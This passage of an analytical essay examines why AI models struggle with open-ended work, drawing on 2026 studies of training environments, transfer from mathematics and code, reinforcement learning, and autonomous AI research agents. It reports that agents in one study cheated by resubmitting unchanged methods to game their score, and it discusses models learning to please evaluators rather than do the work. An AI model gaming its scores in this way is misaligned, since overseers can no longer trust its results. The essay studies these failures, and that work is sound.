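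Ngo was sceptical. The task-based route is plausible for driving, where developers can collect or simulate enormous amounts of practice, but much less plausible for work with few examples, such as designing houses. Drexler's proposal partly addresses this difficulty, since a large job can be divided into tasks that occur more often, but someone still has to divide it, which is a large part of open-ended work.

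Translation has come to combine general and specialised training. Dedicated systems dominated for decades, then general models caught up, and now companies such as Cohere start from a general model and train it further for translation. According to Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, the field has almost fully moved to language models. Machine Translate's *WMT26* reproduces the programme for the 2026 competition, which lists many entries that adapt language models or combine several of them, along with a Northern Sami entry that still uses dictionaries and rules.

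### Building environments

Text records the results of work far more often than the work itself, so developers now also build environments in which models can practise. An environment usually has a task, somewhere to carry it out, and a program or judge that scores the result. For example, a developer can delete one feature from a piece of software, give the model the remaining code and a description of what is missing, and run hidden tests on the code it writes. Other environments imitate an online shop, a spreadsheet or an office inbox. Developers hope that practice in thousands of varied environments will make models broadly better at acting, as training on varied text made them broadly better at prediction. They can also make the tasks longer as models improve.

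Sutton wanted researchers to stop building human knowledge into systems. This programme still depends on human judgement, but in the training environments rather than in the system itself, because somebody has to choose each environment's task and decide how to score it.

Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of good environments holds back progress. In 2020 there was a strong case that it did not. Work on Go had not been held back by the lack of an accurate simulator, and researchers had plenty of Atari games that a single agent could not yet master. OpenAI's Universe disappointed despite offering a large collection of games and other computer tasks. The limits seemed to be algorithms and computing power.

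But unsolved tasks do not necessarily teach general ability. The machines that mastered chess learned only chess, although people had once thought that playing it well would require general intelligence. If researchers suddenly received algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times more computing power, they might still not know what to train on. In that case, training environments are a bottleneck, or soon will be.

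Evolution offers weak evidence on whether broad training and scale are enough. People became intelligent in surroundings that nobody designed, but this doesn't show that suitable environments are common, because anyone who can ask the question must live in a world where general intelligence appeared, even if that was extremely unlikely. Elephants are social and long-lived, have large brains and can handle objects, yet they have no mathematics. Human intelligence may have depended on an unusual combination of conditions, such as language, cooperative hunting, long childhoods and dexterous hands.

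GPT-3 made some people more optimistic about this view, because it learned far more from ordinary text than they had expected. Experience since then suggests that useful training tasks can still run short. After an early stage of training, Cohere's translation model handled more than 90% of its training documents without a major error, so it would have learned little from documents chosen at random. The developers kept only those on which an early version made major errors or did worse than a human translator. A later stage of reinforcement learning, with a language model as the judge, made translations worse in some languages with little data, because the judge was weak in them. More environments help only if their tasks are hard enough for the model to learn from and their scoring is reliable.

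### Coverage can look like generalisation

A system trained on almost everything will rarely meet anything unfamiliar, so it may seem to generalise broadly when it is only generalising locally over a very large area. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* attributes a strong version of this objection to Chollet, who held in 2024 that language models appear to reason only because they have seen so many problems that they can match a new one to a familiar pattern. He concluded that scaling them up would never let them do the work of AI researchers. Later results on his own ARC-AGI tests make the strong version hard to defend, but a high score on familiar work is still weak evidence of how a system would do on unfamiliar work.

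Tencent's translation models are a clear example. The previous generation, Hy-MT2, officially covered 38 languages. The team tested Hy-MT2 and its successor on 33 main languages and 64 others that Hy-MT2 had not covered, each paired with Chinese.

| Model | Parameters | Score on 33 main languages | Score on 64 further languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT2 | 1.8 billion | 80.8 | 24.4 |
| Hy-MT2 | 7 billion | 86.5 | 37.8 |
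| Hy-MT2 | 30 billion | 90.4 | 63.9 |
| Hy-MT3, which covers 102 languages | 30 billion | 94.1 | 91.5 |

The last two rows of the table show how much of the model's success came from extending its training to more languages. The last row alone could suggest that the model can translate anything. The table also gives some support for scale. The three versions of Hy-MT2 officially covered the same languages, and performance fell far less for the largest than for the smallest on languages outside that set. The larger model could have generalised better, since many languages share words and grammar. However, the pretraining text may also have included some of the 64 languages, and a larger model could have retained more of it.

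To tell whether a system has learned something general or is relying on familiar examples, researchers need a task it does well, and a change that keeps the solution the same but makes the task unlike anything in the training data. If performance collapses after the change, the system was relying on familiar examples. Ideally, researchers would compare several changes, each further from the training data than the last, to see how quickly performance falls.

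One such test uses puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. The solver gets a starting arrangement, a target and a few rules, such as moving only blocks with nothing on top of them. Researchers then disguise the puzzle by renaming the objects and actions but keep the rules the same, so it is the same problem for a solver that reasons from the rules. When *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* first appeared, even the largest models did badly on ordinary block puzzles and solved almost none of the disguised ones.

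The disguised puzzles were not an entirely fair test, because some versions said that one object could "feast" another, which goes against normal English usage, and others replaced words with random strings of letters. People would find those versions nearly incomprehensible too. A better test would use invented words that behave like ordinary ones, and would also measure how much people's performance drops. The essay's writer later added that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had done much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, and took this as significant evidence that language models can reason generally.

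A model can also fail a long puzzle for a simpler reason. AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken suggested that models might just be unreliable, so that occasional slips ruin most long attempts. Scale could plausibly fix that. Researchers can separate the two causes by comparing plain and disguised puzzles of the same length, since unreliability alone should affect both equally.

Outsiders can rarely run a clean test of the most capable models because they do not know what the training data contain. For example, people have disputed whether Opus 5 had practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

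### Whether the distinction matters

Coverage and generalisation may not really be opposites. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who had called GPT-3 a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo thinks there is a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, and that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them at a higher level of abstraction.

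Addition shows why a network might learn a general procedure instead of memorizing answers. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and a table of all the answers would take up roughly 9 million bits. A short program that adds digit by digit and carries takes up far less space and also works on longer numbers. Training a network with limited capacity to predict a great many sums therefore favors the procedure. But the network may instead learn a collection of shortcuts that work on most of the sums it has seen. Some models write advanced proofs but fail at multiplication, which suggests that this happens.

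A more practical reply is that broad coverage may be general enough for economic purposes. Someone who wants a contract translated into Estonian does not care whether the model could translate a language missing from its training data. Much professional work consists of variations on familiar cases. People are not fully general either. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out that few of us could play noughts and crosses in seven dimensions in our heads, though the rules are simple. If developers can cover nearly every task that anyone will pay for, their systems might be almost as useful even if they remain weak at truly new ones.

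This argument is convincing for short tasks, but long projects need much more complete coverage. Suppose a project involves 50 decisions and a system's training has prepared it for 99% of the situations in which they arise. If the situations are independent, 39% of projects will contain at least one unfamiliar situation. To bring that down to 5%, training would have to cover 99.9% of situations. A system that recognises an unfamiliar situation and asks for help would do better than these figures suggest, but it would need people who can supply the answer.

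Training cannot include every combination of circumstances. If a business decision depends on ten factors and each can take five values, there are nearly 10 million combinations. A system that has learned how each factor matters can handle combinations that were not in its training, but this requires some generalisation, and the system will make mistakes where the factors interact in unexpected ways.

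Training coverage also goes out of date, because new laws, products and competitors create situations that earlier training could not have included. Developers would have to keep adding to the training. They can do this fairly quickly for a new language once they have enough text and people who can judge the translations. But a new kind of business may have no examples to train on yet, and even its founders may not know what counts as running it well.

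## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones

When nobody knows how to score a new kind of business, developers can train a system on tasks they can score, such as mathematics and programming, and hope the skill carries over. The six views lead to different expectations about how much of it will carry over.

If broad training and scale are enough, practice at mathematics and code should also improve open-ended work, because all three require reasoning. If missing feedback is the obstacle, the improvement should be small until someone adds a way to judge open-ended work. The other views predict something in between. If the system lacks information about methods, practice should help where a method serves both kinds of task. Checking each step helps with a budget as well as a proof, but factorising a polynomial doesn't help choose a shop's location. Built-in assumptions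 carry over only as far as the tasks share structure. If present systems learn too little from each experience, transfer should be poor, as with Sutskever's example of a student who practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. If acting is the hard part, practice at answering questions should help little with tasks in which the system must look for information before deciding.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

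Developers usually train models on mathematics with a verifier and on conversation with a reward model. A comparison of the two therefore changes both the prompts and the reward, and cannot show which of them mattered. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. Their main experiments began with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that had completed pretraining but had no training as a chatbot. Each run used about 5,000 prompts, went through them 15 times, and used the same learning algorithm. The prompts came from three sources:

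- Mathematics: competition problems with known answers.
- Web: questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering but also business, economics and history.
- Chat: open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% concerned mathematics or statistics.

For the mathematics problems, the verifier was a program that compared the model's final answer with the known answer. For the web questions, a small language model made the comparison. The reward model scored the whole response without seeing a known answer, so it could also score responses to the chat prompts.

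The researchers then gave every model five tests of mathematics and science, two of programming and two of conversation. In both conversation tests, another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compared the model's responses with those of a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo for comparison. Its score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and uses an older version of GPT-4. The table gives results for both conversation tests and two of the checkable tests, MATH500 for mathematics and HumanEval for programming.

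| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
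| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward had little effect on the checkable scores but a large effect on the conversation scores. With a verifier, AlpacaEval 2 scores stayed at 35.1 or below. With the reward model, they rose from 34.3 to 61.2 as the prompts became more open-ended. More training with the verifier did not make up the difference. An existing model trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many web prompts scored only 30.3.

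These results support the feedback view, but less strongly than the gap between 29.9 and 61.2 suggests, because training on mathematics also improved open-ended performance considerably. The starting model scored only 4.3, so training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the improvement that training on chat prompts with the reward model did. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71%.

Much of the improvement may have come from the model learning to give an answer and stop. A quarter of the starting model's Arena-Hard responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3% after training on mathematics. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training it on chat prompts with the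 reward model raised the scores to 35.1 and 45.9. This model also improved less at mathematics, so it had less new skill to carry over, but the result suggests that little of the transfer in the first experiment came from better reasoning about open-ended requests.

Transfer from open-ended chat to mathematics was surprisingly strong. The chat prompts contained very little mathematics, yet they raised the MATH500 score almost as much as the mathematics problems did. A run with only 1,000 chat prompts reached 76.4. Reasoning improved as well as answer formatting, with reasoning errors falling from 26.6% of problems to 20.0% after training on the full set of chat prompts. Training with a verifier helped more on the hardest competition problems, where mathematics training scored 14.3 and chat training 11.7. A model is unlikely to learn much mathematics from a few dozen prompts, so the chat training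 probably brought out ability that the model already had from pretraining.

Verifier training can also undo some of the gain in conversation. When the researchers trained the model that scored 61.2 further, using mathematics problems and a verifier, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 52.2.

### What an AI judge of chat answers measures

A high AlpacaEval 2 score may reflect biases shared by the reward model and the judge. The reward model was trained on preferences between answers, and the judge is a language model with its own biases. If both rate answers higher for a confident tone and neat headings, training with the reward model will raise the judge's score, whether or not the answers become more useful.

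Yin and colleagues ruled out some simple versions of this. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order on AlpacaEval 2: 8.9 for mathematics with a verifier, 11.4 for web questions with a verifier and 21.9 for chat with the reward model. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7. With the original judge, the lead remained after a statistical correction for length and formatting. Two smaller reward models also produced high scores, though they came from the same family and were trained on the same preference data.

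All of these checks use language models as judges, which may favor the same kinds of responses. A test scored without such a judge would be a stronger check. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* while comparing kinds of reward. They used the same reward model to train two models that already followed instructions, then tested them on both Arena-Hard and IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit.

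| Model | Arena-Hard, before and after | IFEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 19.3 → 34.1 | 54.9 → 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1 → 53.6 | 69.7 → 69.1 |

The judge gave the responses much higher scores on Arena-Hard, but they were no better at meeting requirements that a program could check. This is a reason to distrust the higher scores, though the responses may still have improved in other ways, since a response can give good advice even if it exceeds its word limit.

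The score of 61.2 is therefore good evidence that reward-model training produces short answers that AI judges prefer, but weaker evidence of open-ended ability. None of the tests measured how useful the answers were in practice, such as whether advice on where to stay in Hong Kong turned out to be good once the person arrived.

### Transfer between checkable subjects

Skill carries over unevenly even among tasks that all have right answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models trained for reasoning and found that most that did well at mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other areas. The kind of training best predicted whether skill carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some.

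To test this directly, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics. One imitated correct solutions from a larger model, and the other received a reward for correct answers.

| Average score | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
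| Tasks needing little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The figure of 51.0 is the average of the four scores that Huan and colleagues list, although they print 60.0. The imitating model's score fell sharply on the last group of tasks. This may be because imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, as measurements inside the two models showed.

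The gains from reinforcement learning are narrower than the averages suggest. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. In the last group, more than half of the gain came from a test of questions about a passage, on which the starting model had scored only 10.0, perhaps because it gave its answers in the wrong form. The instruction-following score barely changed, from 69.2 to 70.0. The researchers scored all of these tests by accuracy, so none of them was open-ended.

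In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between six subjects by training models on 3,000 examples from each subject separately, and on all 18,000 together. Mathematics, code and science improved after training on almost any of the subjects. Logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program would do improved substantially only after training on the subject itself. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on any subject could bring out what the model already knew.

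Skill learned on one checkable task can fail to carry over even to another checkable task. One open model with 32 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, scored 47.5% on a competition mathematics exam, while a model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six subjects scored 34.9%. But on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the mathematics model scored 0.5% and the broadly trained one 45.2%. Answers to both kinds of task can be checked perfectly, so the mathematics model lacked feedback on the puzzles only because its training didn't include them. If it had learned general reasoning habits from mathematics, it should have scored higher on the puzzles.

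Training on more subjects did help, as the model trained on all six matched or beat the specialised ones in most cases, with little sign of interference. Training on harder problems had mixed results. When the researchers removed the easier mathematics problems, scores on the same competition exam rose by 5.9 points, but scores on a basic programming test fell by 9.2. These results fit the view that breadth matters more than depth in any one subject. They also mean that a developer could not rely on harder mathematics problems to improve a model's business plans.

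### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If training with a verifier mostly brings out what a model already knows, it may not add abilities at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, began a long dispute by testing this. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

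pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving problem A and a 2% chance of solving problem B on each attempt. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B.

| | Average success, 1 attempt | Average success, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful than the original to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for mathematics, programming and problems about pictures. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

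Lucky guesses could explain some of these successes, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had answered 25, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, whereas imitating a stronger model's solutions could add some. Together with the results of Huan and colleagues, this means developers face a tradeoff, because imitation is better than reinforcement learning at adding abilities but worse at preserving the model's other abilities.

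Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that the fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. Training usually makes about eight attempts at each problem. If just one succeeds, the model's chance of success is probably around one in eight, so it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem cannot improve its pass@256, but does make the model's attempts less varied. In their experiment, the last three-quarters of training raised first-attempt success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

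After training, some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successful attempt so far, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. The model could learn from these problems because each failure was scored as −1, which makes a failed approach less likely even without a success to compare it with.

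A little outside help can have a larger effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts to find the limit of a model's ability, then gave it worked solutions to 20 problems around that limit before each round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the original models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the solutions came from a teacher, the result agrees with Yue and colleagues that new abilities can come from imitation, and it suggests that the imitation may need few examples.

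In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Practice on the rare digits at first increased the range of cases a network could solve, but prolonged training made it forget the common ones. They found a similar pattern in language models, where hard problems did most to extend ability but long training on them damaged performance on easy ones. Forgetting cancels the gains in a subject the model already knows well, but the gains show up in an unfamiliar subject because there is little to forget. This matches the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose training extended what models could solve in zebra puzzles but left their smaller model behind the original on competition mathematics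 after 64 attempts.

Some evidence still supports the sceptics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed models' final output but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved and says that the outcome depends on how close the model already is to solving the task. That seems the most reasonable reading. Reinforcement learning can add abilities, but mostly on tasks slightly harder than those the model can already solve, and much of standard training uses tasks outside that range.

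The dispute matters less for open-ended work in one respect, because making good first attempts more likely is valuable there even if it adds no ability. A high pass@256 is useful only to someone who can identify the successful attempt, and a shop owner cannot sign 256 leases to see which location is best. But training for better first attempts requires a way to reward good open-ended work. If pretraining has already given models much of the necessary ability, as the results from chat training suggest, a good judge of open-ended quality could be more useful than further practice at mathematics.

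### From short tasks to long ones

When a task is long, greater reliability at each step can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves the small steps a model can already do, which lets it complete chains of reasoning that were previously out of reach. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts, and has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If practice raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete the task 35% of the time.

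There is some evidence that skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of linked mathematics problems, in which the second needs the answer to the first. Training on these pairs instead of separate problems raised accuracy on chains of three linked problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion.

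Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Models trained on small puzzles could solve larger ones, including some whose solutions had a structure the models had not practised. They did worst when most of the calculation was nested on the right, as in 20 − (9 − (5 − 2)), even compared with other solutions of the same depth. The difficulty of a longer task therefore depends on more than the number of steps.

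Models combine different skills less reliably than they repeat one. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved models' individual mathematical skills, but the gains often did not carry over to problems that required two of them together. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on the roots of polynomials did not improve results on problems that combined them. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most cases. Later, larger models may combine skills better, but these tests were all mathematics problems with definite answers.

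Long open-ended tasks also differ from short ones in what they require. A shop owner who wants higher sales today can put up a sign or cut prices. Over five years, sales depend more on the location, the staff and the shop's reputation, and constant discounts may do harm. Training that scores a system within minutes does not reward it for giving up a small gain now for a larger one later. The system may also never practise asking a question and waiting for the answer, or abandoning a plan after a month. The experiments of Yin and colleagues could not test these skills because the model gave a single response to each prompt, limited to 3,072 tokens in training.

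Some skills should carry over to open-ended tasks. A system that forecasts well over 1, 10 and 100 minutes will plausibly do fairly well over 1,000, because the task stays much the same. Developers could also train a system to follow many kinds of instruction in simulated settings of increasing length, and expect it to go on following them in a project that takes a year. But short practice may not show whether the system has learned to follow instructions or to produce whatever the evaluator will rate highly. Both habits earn the same score when the evaluator can see everything that matters, but they lead to different choices when a plan that will fail later still looks good at the time of marking.

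Slow results can still be useful for testing, which needs far fewer of them than training does. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of a huge number of attempts, whereas a developer choosing between finished systems needs only enough results to compare them. A test can therefore cost thousands of times more than a training score and take months. It also provides much less information, since choosing the best of eight systems supplies at most three bits. That is enough to avoid a bad system but not to train a system to run a shop.

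### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing studies leave out either open-ended tasks or any measure of results beyond an AI judge's opinion. A better experiment would start with a model that already follows instructions, so that learning to give a proper answer could not pass for transfer. Researchers would make four copies and give three of them the same amount of further training:

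1. The first gets no further training.
2. The second practises short mathematics and programming tasks with a verifier.
3. The third practises short open-ended tasks with a reward model.
4. The fourth divides its practice equally between the two.

The researchers would then give all four copies open-ended tasks that take a person an hour, a day or a month, in subjects left out of the training. The hour-long task might be to suggest improvements to a small online shop, and the month-long one to run it. People who did not know which copy had done the work would judge it, and the researchers would record what happened afterwards, such as whether the shop made money or customers returned. An AI judge from a different family of models would score the same work, to show how well its scores predicted those results.

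If broad training on checkable tasks is enough, the second copy should do clearly better than the first at every task length. If training also needs a judge of open-ended quality, only the third and fourth copies should improve much. If the third scores higher with the AI judge but doesn't get better results, it has learned from the reward model how to appeal to judges. If training helps with the hour-long tasks but not the month-long ones, the obstacle is the step from short to long work, which neither kind of practice covered.

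The experiment would be expensive but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one copy's work 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 comparisons of the two copies' work at each task length. The month-long tasks could run at the same time, and each would need to produce only one result because nobody would be training on them.

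## How AI systems perform when the task is not laid out for them

Two studies from the summer of 2026 come close to making part of this comparison. Both had the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, carry out long research projects by itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) set a fixed test of success, and its agents succeeded on all ten projects. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) failed on both of their projects, which had no fixed test.

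### Research with a score

Chen and colleagues chose ten ways in which language models misbehave, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong, or making claims that a source does not support. For each fault, the agents had to find a way of training a small model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so that it showed the fault less often. Five agents worked on a fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each repeated the same steps:

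1. Read a survey of earlier research, which other agents had prepared, and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. Choose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. Get the code approved by a monitor, then train the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returns a score.
5. Post the result for the other agents to read.

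The score came from three to five public tests of the fault. For each test, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of zero. The agents therefore had to find methods that improved the results on every test. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

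For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. The best methods also worked in most simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A method counted as successful if it made a fault less common, even if the fault did not disappear. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

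That comparison favors the agents. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts.

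People set the goal and the test but let the agents choose their methods. This counts against a strong form of the first view, that a system fails because nobody has told it which methods to use. However, the agents did not have to invent much. On sycophancy, where a model agrees with a mistaken user, 98% of their methods built on one approach from the literature. The result fits the feedback view well, since the agents could try many ideas and get a reliable score for each. It also fits the view that broad training is enough, because a general model did the work.

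### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues took the main question from each of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data from a new distribution.

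Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing credit, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. The persona paper got 2, a rejection, and the paper on changed data got 1, a strong rejection.

The agents repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, so engineering was not the problem. The reviewers praised the literature searches and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

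When those ideas ran into trouble, the agents dropped them after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data and settled for less interesting claims. In the project on changed data, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. Although about 110 hours remained before the original deadline, it never tried a fundamentally different approach and instead wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

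The agents got feedback from a separate copy of the model, which reviewed their drafts as a conference referee would and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

A shortage of feedback during the task therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A shortage of feedback in training may still explain why the model was bad at using criticism, since developers can seldom score whole research projects. The automatic reviewer was also less informative than it seems, because it rejected every draft and nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

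The early rejections fit better with the view about acting in unfamiliar situations. An agent that abandons an idea after one small test treats weak evidence as conclusive. If it had accounted for its uncertainty, it would have run a larger test before giving up.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had little money for testing its best idea properly.

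The study covered only two projects, a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the questions. Some of the study's researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The instructions required a paper, so an agent that had found nothing worth publishing could not report that instead. Still, both reviewers were confident in their verdicts, and the agents' own reviewer agreed that the papers were not good enough.

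### Why the two results are hard to compare

The studies used the same model, but they differed in much more than whether the agents had a score.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a named fault in a small model | Answer a research question in a publishable paper |
| Judge | Automatic tests after every attempt | A researcher who had worked on the question, at the end |
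| Standard | Better than the untrained model | Acceptance at a leading conference |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per fault | One paper per question |
| Time | Five agents for up to 48 hours | One agent, with helpers, for six days |

Differences in spending explain little of the gap. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours would cost around $960 to run. The agents in the second study could have spent three times as much, but spent between $1,000 and $1,250. These figures exclude the cost of the computers the agents used to run their experiments.

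The standard used to judge the work probably matters a great deal. Conference referees did not judge the short papers that Chen and colleagues' agents wrote, and they might have rejected the many that described variations on familiar methods too. Conversely, somebody could turn the question about changed data into a narrow task by collecting tables whose data had changed in known ways and scoring each detector by how many changes it caught and how many false alarms it raised. Opus 4.8 might then do well, but deciding what counts as a change and which tables to include is a large part of the original research.

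Chen and colleagues picked faults that existing tests could measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of research on making AI behave as intended are hard to supervise, so both people and agents may miss systematic errors and become falsely confident. For example, they may mistake a bad argument that no detector can work for a finding, whereas a test score exposes a bad training method within an hour.

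### Hard problems with a perfect test

Low scores on open-ended work may reflect its difficulty rather than its open-endedness, and mathematics helps to separate the two. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) made a benchmark from 68 conjectures that Bloom considered the most interesting and difficult of those still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in the proof assistant Lean.

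The 68 problems in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) are narrow tasks with an almost perfect test, but the five models tested solved almost none of them. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can take a huge amount of work. One proof by an OpenAI model took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on an earlier result that nobody had yet translated.

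A perfect test makes further attempts worthwhile. Epoch AI also ran Astra with larger budgets and different setups, at a cost of more than $220,000, and it solved five of the problems in all. Astra solved two of the five in only one attempt out of three, but the checker identified the successful attempt immediately. If Kirgis and colleagues had run their agents 100 times on a question, an expert would have had to read 100 papers to find out whether any were good.

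By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved. Many of those solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The list includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and with or without AI, so it is not a benchmark score. But it shows how quickly even famous open problems can be solved when a program can check the answers, which supports both the feedback view and the view that scale is enough.

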